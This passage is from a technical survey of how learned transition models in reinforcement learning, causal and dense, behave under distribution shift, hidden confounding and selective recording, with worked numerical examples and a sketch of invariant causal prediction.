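# Causal world models and black-box transition models: how learned dynamics hold up under distribution shift and selection bias

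## Transition models, causal graphs and the kinds of shift

A transition model, or dynamics model, is a learned function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. For a car, the state s might list position, speed and heading, and the action a might be the pressure on each pedal. The model returns a probability distribution over the next state, written P(s' | s, a). It is usually called a world model when an agent uses it to plan, evaluate policies or generate practice experience. Many world models predict a compressed internal ("latent") description of the scene instead of measured variables. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of object now called world models, including video generators with no role in control. The older sense, a model that predicts the consequences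 of actions, is what matters for a machine that has to act.

Most transition models come from ordinary supervised training. Someone collects a log of transitions (s, a, s'), and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average error on the log as small as possible, typically

min over θ of the average of −log P_θ(s' | s, a).

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the log, and could be a human driver, a scripted controller or an earlier version of the agent. Because ERM minimises an average, it weights each situation by how often it occurs in the log and gives almost no weight to situations that the behaviour policy avoided.

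To plan with the model, a program proposes several action sequences and runs each through the model step by step, feeding every predicted state back in as the next input. It then picks the sequence with the best predicted result. Policy evaluation uses the same loop, but a candidate policy π supplies the actions, and the output is an estimate of the policy's return, J(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Both uses need a model because they involve actions that the behaviour policy would not have chosen. Yu and colleagues point out that planners and optimisers tend to favour regions where a model is overoptimistic, so a model that is accurate on average can still fail badly at the point the planner selects.

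### Dense models and causal graphs

In a dense, or black-box, transition model, every predicted variable may depend on every input. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense network predicts the next angle of door A from both doors, the clock and the robot's action. The prediction can go wrong if door B is later at an angle missing from the training data, or if the clock shows a new hour, even though neither door B nor the clock affects door A.

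A causal transition model predicts each variable from its direct causes only, which the literature calls its parents:

P(s' | s, a) = ∏_j P(s'_j | parents of s'_j).

Here s'_j is the j-th variable of the next state, and its parents are some subset of the current variables and the action. The graph has two columns, with the current variables and the action on the left, at time t, and the next-step variables on the right, at time t+1. An arrow runs from left to right wherever there is a direct influence. In the room, door A and the action point to the next state of door A, door B and the action point to the next state of door B, and the clock points only to its own next state. A common way to build this, used in *Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022), is to give each variable its own small network and multiply that network's inputs by a row of ones and zeros, with a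 one for each parent.

The missing arrows, rather than the product itself, make the model causal, since a dense network can also predict its variables one at a time. Writing the model as a product does assume that the next-step variables are independent of each other once s and a are fixed. Wang and colleagues concede that this need not hold for rich observations such as images. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) relaxes the assumption by also allowing arrows between variables within the new time step.

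The graph can come from an expert or from data. Wang and colleagues learn it from data, drawing an arrow from variable i to variable j only if leaving i out of the inputs, while keeping all the others, makes the prediction of j noticeably worse. This method requires a list of variables, which raw observations such as camera pixels don't provide. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) treat finding the variables as a separate problem. Raw observations must be turned into entities and attributes before a graph can be built, and the data may not determine them uniquely.

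### The wipers and the brake

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration. A car's speed depends on the gas and brake pedals, not the wipers. But a model trained on rainy days predicts deceleration whenever the wipers go on, because wiper use and deceleration occur together in the rain.

The wiper is a spurious variable, an input that correlates with the predicted variable in the training data without being one of its causes. In the linear case that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the spurious input is nearly a rescaled copy of a causal one:

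x_spurious = g · x_causal + ε, with ε small.

Suppose the true rule is y = β · x_causal, and that in the rainy log x_spurious = g · x_causal + ε, where ε is tiny. For any number λ, the rule y = (β − λg) · x_causal + λ · x_spurious then predicts β · x_causal + λε, which is off by only λε. All these rules therefore fit the rainy log about equally well, and training error gives almost no reason to prefer the one with λ = 0. On a dry day, a driver may run the wipers to clear dust. The wiper then no longer tracks the brake, and the error grows to λ times the gap between x_spurious and g · x_causal.

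The example becomes harder if standing water also drags on the tyres and no sensor records rain. The wipers then provide information about deceleration that the pedals don't, so the best predictor on the rainy log will use them. Deleting the wiper arrow would make predictions less accurate in the rain but more accurate in the dry.

### Mechanisms, interventions and gaps in the log

A mechanism is the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes and noise:

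s'_j = f_j(parents of s'_j, u_j),

where u_j stands for everything random or left out. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, give the usual assumption about mechanisms, which is that they stay the same unless somebody intervenes on them.

An intervention replaces some mechanisms and leaves the others alone. If I is the set of replaced ones, the new transition law is

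P_new(s' | s, a) = ∏_{j not in I} P(s'_j | parents) × ∏_{j in I} P_new(s'_j | parents).

Setting a variable to a fixed value from outside is a special case, written do(·). Here, do(a) replaces whatever rule normally picks the action with the fixed value a. A planner needs P(s' | s, do(a)), but the distribution estimated from a log is P(s' | s, a).

The two can differ when there is a hidden confounder: an unrecorded variable c that influences both the action and the next state. The signature is

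P(c | s, a) ≠ P(c | s),

meaning that the choice of action carries information about c. Take a driver who spots black ice that the car's sensors miss, and brakes gently because of it. The log pairs gentle braking with ice, so a model fitted to it will exaggerate how much stopping distance gentle braking costs on a dry road. Merely failing to observe something is less serious. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove that if the recorded history contains everything the behaviour policy used, the logged and interventional laws agree wherever the log has data, even with the masses and frictions of the objects unobserved. An unrecorded mass makes the forecast less certain, but it confounds the log only if unrecorded information about it also reached whoever chose the actions.

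Yu and colleagues say this favourable case holds for fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots. They say it does not hold for the increasingly popular practice of learning from videos of people, where another learned model has to guess the actions from the footage.

Overlap is the condition that the behaviour policy, μ, tried every action of interest with positive probability in every state of interest:

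μ(a | s) > 0.

If a controller always brakes at red lights, its data contain no examples of what happens when a car drives through one, and removing every confounder would not add them.

### What can change, and where

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of interaction into factors. Leaving out the reward, they are

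p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s' | s, a).

The system is in a state s, the sensors turn it into an observation o, a policy picks an action, and the system moves to its next state according to a transition law. To make a dataset, somebody must also decide which records to keep. Each kind of shift acts on a different part of this process, and some leave the transition law unchanged.

A shift in initial states changes p(s) at the start of an episode. For example, a delivery robot that always started from a depot in training now starts from a car park.

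Policy shift is a change in p(a | s, o). For example, the log comes from cautious drivers, but the planner proposes overtaking. Within a few steps, the new actions lead to unfamiliar states too. Wibowo and colleagues class this as a problem of data coverage rather than a shift when it arises only because the learned policy differs from the one that gathered the data, but the transition model receives unfamiliar inputs in either case.

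Irrelevant variables can change on their own, as when the wipers run on a dry road or the clock in the robot's room shows a new hour. This changes p(s) or the mechanism for the wipers or clock, but not the mechanism for speed or for the angle of door A.

Observation shift is a change in p(o | s). Fog on a lens is a common example, and Wibowo and colleagues construct one that is harder to detect. At first, a robot starts 70 per cent of its runs on the left, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later, it starts only 30 per cent of its runs on the left, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" at the start of 70 per cent of runs in both periods, so the change can't be detected from the images alone until the robot moves. None of the robustness studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for review tested a change in the observation mechanism.

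Mechanism shift changes p(s' | s, a). If a road ices over or a robot gets a longer arm, the same action in the same state has a different result. In a causal model, this is an intervention on one or a few factors of the product. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a delivery rover that moves from a temperate city to somewhere with different friction, visibility and mechanical stress. Friction affects the dynamics and visibility affects the sensors, so a single move can combine a mechanism shift with an observation shift.

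Selection bias comes from how the training data were produced, and it has two forms. In biased action choice, the behaviour policy chooses actions based on the state, which distorts p(a | s, o) in the log. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a controller pushes a ball towards the line y = 62.5, and pushes harder the further away the ball is. Under the true dynamics, the next position is y + a on average. But the controller sets a close to (62.5 − y)/15, so in the log y is close to 62.5 − 15a and the next position is close to 62.5 − 14a. Larger upward pushes therefore appear to send the ball lower. A lane-keeping system that steers hard only when the car has drifted would create the same misleading pattern. In the ball example, overlap holds in theory because the controller adds random noise, which gives every push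 a positive probability, but unusual pushes rarely occur in a finite log.

The other form is selective recording, where whether a record is kept depends on its content. With R = 1 marking a kept record, the analyst has P(s, a, s' | R = 1) instead of P(s, a, s'). If a gripper lifts a cup in six attempts out of ten and the laboratory saves only the successes, every attempt in the log is a success. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe robot data as dominated by successful demonstrations. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) notes that imitation learning typically discards failed attempts, even though a failed grasp is a valid record of the physics. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that released robot world models predicted success-like futures for actions that had failed when executed.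 Selective recording may not be the only cause. As they observe, a model can fit a log with just one action per starting situation without distinguishing that action's result from any other's, so thin overlap could produce much the same error.

### The two claims

The case for causal models depends on mechanisms staying fixed while other things change. If the rule linking pedals to speed is the same in rain and sun, a model that predicts speed from that rule alone should transfer from one to the other. When a mechanism does change, only that part of the model needs relearning. This argument relies on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that naturally occurring shifts alter only a few mechanisms at a time. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) contrasts the causal factorisation with a non-causal one, where a shift means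 retuning the whole model. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, adds that if each variable has its own mechanism, a model can predict the effect of two interventions never tried together by combining parts it learned separately.

Related statistical methods look directly for invariant relations, meaning relations that are the same in all of the several environments being compared. Environments are data sources whose distributions differ because something changed between them. The best-known of these methods are invariant causal prediction (ICP) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

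The rival claim is that a dense model can learn the same law without a graph. Madapathi acknowledges that when the agent conditions on the full state and its own action, and there is no hidden confounder, the logged and interventional laws coincide, so a generic network can learn the right one from enough data covering the relevant states and actions. If the data also included dry days with the wipers running, the wiper's weight should shrink towards zero. On this view, the remedy for shift is broader data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports an experiment that trained the same latent dynamics model on two datasets. Both contained the same 200 expert demonstrations plus another 1,000 robot episodes, which came from an earlier policy with more varied behaviour in one set and from the final, narrower policy in the other. Training on the more varied set gave lower error on held-out episodes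 at every prediction horizon on both tasks. The comparison did not include a causal model, so the result supports using broader data but does not show that a graph would add nothing.

Yang and colleagues reply that a larger predictor may interpolate better without becoming invariant to new masses, layouts or contact patterns. The disagreement is sharpest over cases the logged data does not cover. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes to settle it by giving both kinds of model equal compute and querying them on interventions outside the training distribution. If the unstructured models match the causal ones, the case for explicit structure is overstated. Otherwise, the unstructured models should handle action substitutions seen in training but degrade sharply on new objects and delayed effects, while the causal models decline more gently.

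## Theory: which shifts leave the transition law unchanged

Suppose the recorded state s is complete and Markov, meaning that s and the action a contain everything in the past that bears on the next state. Then it makes no difference to the correct answer who chose the actions in the log. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, rewrite a decision process as deterministic rules fed by independent noise, which makes the reason easy to see. With a complete state, the rules for one step are

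a = f_μ(s, u_a) and s' = f(s, a, u_s).

Swapping the behaviour policy μ for another policy replaces the first rule and leaves the second alone. In a large log, the share of records with a given s, a and s' is therefore

d_μ(s) · μ(a | s) · T(s' | s, a),

where d_μ(s) is how often μ visited s, and T is the true transition law. To get the conditional distribution of s', divide by the share of records with that s and a, which is d_μ(s) · μ(a | s). Both policy terms cancel, leaving T.

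The training loss behaves the same way. On a large log, the average of −log P_θ(s' | s, a) equals a constant plus

Σ d_μ(s) · μ(a | s) · KL(T(· | s, a) ‖ P_θ(· | s, a)),

summed over states and actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions are equal. A different policy changes the weights in this sum, but every term with a positive weight still reaches its minimum at P_θ = T. Adding a correct causal graph doesn't move the minimum either, since T already factorises along the graph. A dense model and a causal model thus have the same correct target.

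This holds under two conditions, both of which appear in a theorem in *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026). The theorem is about counterfactual world models, which take an observed transition and predict how it would have gone under another action. Training recovers the right answer whichever policy gathered the data, but only for inputs the training data cover, and only if some setting of the parameters matches the truth. Both conditions also apply to ordinary transition models. Where the weight is zero, the loss does not depend on T. If the network is too small to represent T, the loss weights determine which errors it makes, so the behaviour policy matters again.

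### Why the two kinds of model still differ

In the wiper example, only the small error ε separates the wiper reading from a rescaled brake reading. If deceleration has noise of standard deviation σ, then a regression on n records estimates the weight on the wipers with a standard error of about

σ / (√n · sd(ε)).

With σ = 1 and sd(ε) = 0.01, the standard error of that weight is about 1 with ten thousand records and 0.1 with a million. A causal model sets the weight to its correct value, zero, from the start because its mask removes the input. For this weight, a correct graph therefore replaces a very large dataset. If the graph wrongly removes a real cause, more data can't correct the error, because the input stays masked.

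Regularisation can make a dense model assign weight to inputs that have no causal effect. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the smallest weights that fit the log. If the wiper and brake readings are almost identical, these weights split the brake's true effect equally between the brake and the wipers.

A causal graph also reduces how much overlap a model needs. In the room with two doors and a clock, suppose each door has ten possible angles, the clock shows 24 hours and the robot has five actions. A lookup table for door A that uses every input has 10 × 10 × 24 × 5 = 12,000 cells, and one that uses only door A and the action has 50. A log can cover all 50 cells while missing most of the 12,000. The gap is smaller for neural networks because they interpolate. With or without the graph, a model has to extrapolate if nobody ever pushed door A when it was nearly shut.

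### What time order rules out, and how spurious inputs return

In ordinary prediction problems, the inputs can include effects of the target. A model that predicts flu from recent contacts and body temperature will lean on temperature, which is a result of the flu. If patients start taking paracetamol before they are examined, that relation changes even though the causes of flu have not. Transition models avoid this problem because their inputs come from time t and their target from time t+1, and an effect can't precede its cause. A non-parent can then carry extra information about the target only through a common cause, and a complete Markov state already contains every common cause. So

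P(s'_j | s, a) = P(s'_j | parents of s'_j),

and the remaining inputs add nothing.

A model that predicts the next-step variables one at a time, feeding each into the next prediction, loses some of this protection unless it predicts causes before their effects. Ceriscioli and Mohan fix such an order. A model that used the reverse order could still match the training distribution, but some of its factors would predict causes from their effects, and a change in one mechanism could alter several of them.

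The argument also assumes that the log contains the true state at time t, and real logs often don't. For example, the wipers are informative because no sensor records the standing water. A delayed sensor has a similar effect. Suppose a car's speed follows v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t, and its speedometer runs one step late, showing v_{t−1}. The next speed is then the reading plus the last two actions. If the log omits the previous action, anything that reveals it, such as whether the brake lamps are lit, becomes a useful input. The lamps don't slow the car, so a model that relies on them will mispredict its speed when a bulb fails.

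Combining redundant measurements can make a predictor less accurate after a shift, even when both measurements are unbiased. Suppose two sensors measure the same speed with independent errors, each with a variance of 1. The best predictor averages them, which cuts the variance to 0.5. If the second sensor degrades to an error variance of 9, the average has a variance of 2.5, worse than the first sensor alone. Both readings are effects of the current speed, not causes of the next speed. The current speed isn't in the log, so a graph drawn over the readings doesn't include a true parent of the next speed.

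The usual fix is to give the model more history. The delayed speedometer causes no problem once the inputs include the previous action. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, group all histories that predict the same future and use the groups as states. They note that any such method is limited because the hidden state can carry more information about the next observation than the whole recorded history does. They call their groups "causal states" but define them by prediction rather than intervention. Grouping histories won't help if the person who chose the actions knew something that the history lacks.

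### A hidden confounder changes the target

Suppose a human operator lifts cups with a remote-controlled gripper, using either a normal or a firm grip. Half the cups are wet, which the operator can see but the log doesn't record. The firm grip helps by the same amount on wet and dry cups, but the operator uses it mostly on wet ones.

| | Dry cup (U = 0) | Wet cup (U = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, normal grip | 0.5 | 0.1 |
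| Chance of success, firm grip | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the operator uses the firm grip | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Nine in ten firm grips in the log are on wet cups, so their success rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. Nine in ten normal grips are on dry cups, so their success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. Planning requires the success rate of each grip when it is chosen regardless of whether the cup is wet. Half of all cups are wet, so this rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 for the normal grip and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 for the firm one. The firm grip therefore raises the chance of success by 0.10, even though its success rate in the log is 0.22 lower than the normal grip's.

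More data would make the estimates of 0.46 and 0.24 more precise, but they would still be wrong. Overlap isn't the problem, since the operator tries each grip on each kind of cup at least a tenth of the time. A causal graph over the recorded variables doesn't fix the error either. The only recorded input is the grip, which is a cause of success, so a causal model would correctly include an arrow from grip to success but fit the same two wrong numbers as a dense network.

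The numbers also depend on the operator. If a new operator had the opposite habit and used the firm grip on 90 per cent of dry cups and 10 per cent of wet ones, the log would give 0.14 for the normal grip and 0.56 for the firm one, even though the gripper and the cups had not changed. With a hidden confounder, a pure policy shift therefore changes the conditional distribution that both kinds of model learn. By contrast, the controller described earlier, which pushes a ball towards a line, acts only on the recorded position, so its log has the right conditional distribution, although that distribution is hard to learn from the log.

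*BECAUSE*, a 2024 method for learning from fixed logs, identifies confounders as the primary source of a common problem in that field: a model predicts well, but the policy trained on it performs badly. In the cup example, predictions of 0.46 and 0.24 would score perfectly on held-out records from the first operator, but a planner using them would choose the wrong grip.

### Models that leave out what the policy saw

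A confounder can be hidden from the model even when the sensors record it. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies partial models, which skip most of the observations to save computation. Such a model might predict the reward from the starting state and a list of actions, without generating the images in between. Any information that the policy used to choose its actions but the model doesn't receive then acts as a hidden confounder.

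In their example, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal chance. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But the hugs in a sensible agent's log are mostly with teddies, so a partial model trained on that log predicts a reward close to 1. If staying at home gives 0.6, an agent that plans with the partial model will go into the forest, even though the best policy there has an expected reward of only 0.5.

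The remedy is to give the model an extra variable, z, which lies between the agent's internal state and its action and carries all the state's influence on that action. In causal inference this is called a backdoor variable. One option for z is the action the agent intended before any random exploration. In the bear example, the model learns that the agent intends to hug half the time. It also learns from exploratory moves that a hug yields a reward of 1 when the agent intended it and −0.5 when the agent intended to run. Averaging over the two intentions gives 0.25, the correct expected reward for a hug. This works only if the agent explores enough to try every action under every intention.

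Rezende and colleagues computed the exact models that 500 random policies would produce in the bear problem. The ordinary partial model became more unrealistically optimistic as the policy that collected the data improved, whereas the agent could always achieve the value that the corrected model predicted. In a small Pac-Man game, planners using learned models earned visibly less reward with the ordinary partial model, although adding explicit chance events to the search recovered some of the loss. In a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected model generated food in about half of its rollouts, matching the true odds, while the ordinary model was over-optimistic. The correction covers only changes of policy, and Rezende and colleagues leave other interventions to future work.

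### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, find the same fault in models that both predict and act. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A sequence model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns P(prize | box opened) = 1, because every opened box in the recordings contains a prize. When the model then has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random but still predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

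The error is in the update after acting. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the observation that follows. Ordinary conditioning gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is sound when the expert acted, because the expert knew θ. When the model acted without knowing θ, its choice is an intervention, and the factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

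Ortega and colleagues show the consequences with a five-armed slot machine. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An agent that conditions on its own pull multiplies the odds of that arm being the best, relative to any other, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the arm then fails to pay, the odds should fall to a third, but the net effect is still to double them, so the agent becomes more confident in the arm after a failure. In two of the three twenty-round runs shown, the conditioning agent settles on a wrong arm. When the agent treats its past actions as interventions, all three runs end mostly on the best arm. Three runs are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains why the conditioning agent can settle on a wrong arm.

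They also give a way to train the correct behaviour. The agent acts, and an expert who knows θ then reveals what the expert would have done in that situation. This requires an expert to be available during training. They describe the problem as open when there is only a fixed set of demonstrations. More data would not solve it, because even a log containing every possible sequence of actions and outcomes would be confounded. The confounding does not arise without a hidden common cause, and they add that it is negligible if the observations are rich enough to reveal θ almost at once.

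### Cutting the link between action and confounder

Randomising the actions is the cleanest remedy. If a coin flip determines the grip, wet cups are as common among firm grips as among normal ones, and 0.30 and 0.40 can be read directly from the log. But random actions can be dangerous or wasteful. For complex problems, Rezende and colleagues reject a policy that ignores the state, because it would need enormous amounts of data to reach any interesting situation.

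Recording what the policy saw works just as well if the record is complete. With wetness in the log, the analyst estimates success separately for wet and dry cups and averages over how common each is:

P(s' | do(a)) = Σ_u P(s' | a, u) · P(u).

This is the backdoor adjustment, and it also gives 0.30 and 0.40. In a transition model, this means making u part of the state.

When neither is possible, an instrument may help. The survey *Causality, Machine Learning, and Feature Selection* lists instrumental variables among the methods for settings where controlled experiments are impossible. An instrument is a variable that affects the action, is unrelated to the confounder and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose that on randomly chosen days a screen prompts the operator to grip firmly, which raises the chance of a firm grip from 0.1 to 0.2 for dry cups and from 0.9 to 1 for wet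 ones. Average success rises from 0.35 to 0.36. Dividing that 0.01 by the 0.1 rise in firm grips gives the correct effect, 0.10, even if the analyst can't observe which cups are wet. However, a planner needs a transition law, and this estimate is only a difference between two actions. If the firm grip helped wet cups more than dry ones, the estimate would also describe only the cups for which the prompt changed the operator's choice.

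Data that the learner gathers itself are arguably free of this confounding. When the agent's own program picks the action, it uses only the inputs it holds and random numbers, with no operator who has private knowledge. Given those inputs, the action is therefore independent of anything unrecorded. Rezende and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they point out that designers control the agent's internal graph and can choose which part of it to log.

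The argument is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. In the bear example, the data came from the agent, and the partial model still went wrong because it received less information than the policy had. The model must condition on everything that drove the action, or on a variable such as z that stands in for it. The source of the data also matters. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output enters a web corpus and the model trains on it again as ordinary text, the training will only confirm the model's existing biases. A robot log that mixes the agent's own moves with a human supervisor's unlabelled corrections has a similar defect, because the supervisor may have seen something the agent didn't.

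### Selective recording

A clean log can still mislead if somebody has removed records from it. With R = 1 for a kept record, Bayes' rule gives

P(s' | s, a, R = 1) = T(s' | s, a) · P(R = 1 | s, a, s') / P(R = 1 | s, a).

If the decision to keep a record depends only on s and a, the two recording terms are equal and T is unchanged. A laboratory can therefore discard nine in ten records of a common action without biasing T, although discarding all of them would violate overlap. If the decision depends on s', the terms don't cancel. Suppose a laboratory chooses grips by coin flip, so that the true success rates are 0.40 for the firm grip and 0.30 for the normal grip, and then deletes half the failures. The firm grip's rate becomes 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.57, and the normal grip's becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) = 0.46.

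The firm grip still looks better after the deletion because the odds ratio does not change when selection depends only on the outcome, as Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) note in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*. The firm grip multiplies the odds of success by 14/9 both before and after the deletion. However, the estimated probabilities of success are wrong, and the error compounds over a long plan. A plan that needs five successful lifts in a row has a true chance of about 1 per cent, but the estimate from the filtered log is 6 per cent.

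Deleting whole episodes that ended badly has the same effect at every step. If a laboratory keeps an episode only when it ends in success, the kept records follow

T(s' | s, a) · P(later success | s') / P(later success | s, a),

which tilts each transition towards states from which the behaviour policy went on to succeed. A model fitted to such a log learns physics with a built-in bias towards good luck, which could account for some of the success-like predictions described earlier.

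Bareinboim and colleagues prove that P(y | x) is recoverable from the kept records if and only if R is independent of y given x. When this condition fails, no method can recover it without further assumptions, and their proof of the simplest case shows why. If a gripper succeeds half the time and its laboratory keeps 80 per cent of successes and 40 per cent of failures, two thirds of the kept records are successes. A gripper that succeeds two times in three would leave an identical log in a laboratory that ignores outcomes when deleting records. Randomising the actions wouldn't distinguish the two cases. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) tests whether an experimental result is recoverable under selection by using two copies of the causal graph, one as observed and one under the intervention, linked by the noise they share. Selection on the outcome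 affects the experimental copy through that noise.

Extra information can rescue the estimate. If the laboratory knows that it deleted exactly half the failures, it can count each remaining one twice. If it deleted them all, there is nothing to reweight. Outside data can also help. Suppose staff delete most recordings made in poor light, and poor light makes lifts fail. Writing c for the light level, Bareinboim and colleagues' formula becomes

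P(s' | s, a) = Σ_c P(s' | s, a, c, R = 1) · P(c | s, a).

The first factor comes from the kept recordings, and the second from data that cover every attempt, such as light meter readings. The formula holds only if R is independent of s' given s, a and c.

When data are subject to both selection and confounding, estimating the effect of an action requires adjustment variables that handle both. Hünermund and Bareinboim give a graph in which three sets of variables each remove the confounding, but only one also permits recovery from selection. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) derives assumptions for this combined case. Another approach is to assume more about the shape of the distributions. Bareinboim and colleagues cite James Heckman's 1979 correction from econometrics, which relies on linear relations and normally distributed errors.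 *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) identifies restricted families of distributions for which selection on the outcome becomes tractable. A dense network makes no such assumptions, so these results don't automatically extend to it.

### Carrying a law to a new population

Even a complete, perfectly randomised log describes only the setting it came from. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when a result from one population transports to another. They draw the causal graph and mark each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. They assume that every unmarked variable has the same mechanism in both.

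Their basic example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only difference, and the effect at each age z is the same in both cities, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z),

where the star marks New York. The trial supplies the effects by age, and a census supplies the ages. In general, the formula holds for measured pre-treatment variables z that cut every path from the markers to the outcome once the treatment is set.

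The formula may fail if we measure language skill instead of age. In this version, skill tracks age, which nobody measured, but has no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages younger, the trial result transfers unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs some correction. The recorded variables can have the same distributions in both cases, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the two. For transition models, this means we can't tell from a change in a proxy, such as the wipers, whether the rain has changed or only the drivers' habits.

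One of their corollaries covers policy shift. A marker that points only at the treatment can be ignored, because randomisation in the original trial already removed differences in who receives it. A change in the mix of cups still matters. In a kitchen where 80 per cent of the cups are wet, the normal grip succeeds 18 per cent of the time and the firm grip 28 per cent, instead of the original 30 and 40 per cent. The original figures were correct interventional success rates, but they were averages over the original mix of cups. The transition law P(s' | a, u) stays fixed, but using it in the new kitchen requires knowing how well each grip works on each kind of cup and how many cups are wet.

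If the marker points directly at the outcome, the analyst can't learn the new mechanism from the old data and needs data from the new population. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) brings confounding, selection and transport into one framework. Throughout, the analyst has to specify in advance where the populations might differ.

Ceriscioli and Mohan consider an agent that doesn't know what has changed. They work with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only part of the state and keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. Their causal POMDP represents a shift σ as an intervention on the mechanism of one or more variables. If σ is known, the agent substitutes the altered factors and plans as usual. If it isn't, the agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over states and shifts, and updates it after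 each action a and observation o':

b'(s', σ) ∝ O(s', o') · Σ_s b(s, σ) · ∏_j P(s'_j | parents; σ),

where O(s', o') is 1 if the observation fits the state and 0 otherwise. They prove that for any finite planning horizon, the best achievable value is still a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief. Standard exact POMDP planners depend on that property, and some other ways of modelling uncertainty about the dynamics lose it.

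This result gives the form of the solution but doesn't guarantee that it is easy to compute, since the number of linear pieces can still grow quickly. The agent also needs a correct graph and a list of candidate shifts that includes the real one. Even then, the data may not identify which shift occurred. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that starts landing heads three times in four. The shift could have turned half the tails into heads, or it could have turned all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Both would produce the same observed frequencies.

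### Shift by shift

| Shift | What stays the same | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New initial states, complete state recorded | P(s' \| s, a) | The log may not cover the new states |
| New policy, complete state recorded | P(s' \| s, a) | The log may not cover the new actions |
| New policy, hidden confounder u | P(s' \| s, a, u), and P(s' \| s, do(a)) if the mix of u in each state is unchanged | The logged P(s' \| s, a) changes with the policy, for dense and causal models alike |
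| New mix of a hidden variable u | P(s' \| s, a, u) | Even randomised estimates need reweighting, which requires data on u |
| Change in an irrelevant variable | The mechanisms of the variables it doesn't affect | A dense model may have given it weight |
| Observation shift | P(s' \| s, a) over true states | A law learned over sensor readings changes |
| Mechanism shift | The factors whose mechanisms did not change | The altered factors need new data |
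| Recording that depends on s and a only | P(s' \| s, a) | Overlap disappears where every record is gone |
| Recording that depends on s' or later success | The odds ratio, if the outcome is binary and recording depends on it alone | Recovery needs the deletion rule, outside data or stronger assumptions |

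## Theory: invariant causal prediction and its conditions

The results so far take the causal graph as given. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tries to find the direct causes of one variable, the target, by comparing several environments. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the usual assumption that the distribution of the target given its direct causes is the same in all environments, provided the environments differ only in ways that leave the target's own mechanism unchanged. ICP therefore looks for sets of inputs whose relation to the target stays the same across environments, and reports the inputs that all those sets share.

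### The procedure

Choose a target Y, such as one variable of the next state, and list the candidate inputs. In the linear case, the steps are:

1. For every subset S of the candidates, including the empty set, test whether a regression of Y on S has the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment.
2. Keep each set that the test does not reject at level α, which is often 0.05.
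3. Output the intersection of the sets that remain.

A quick version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

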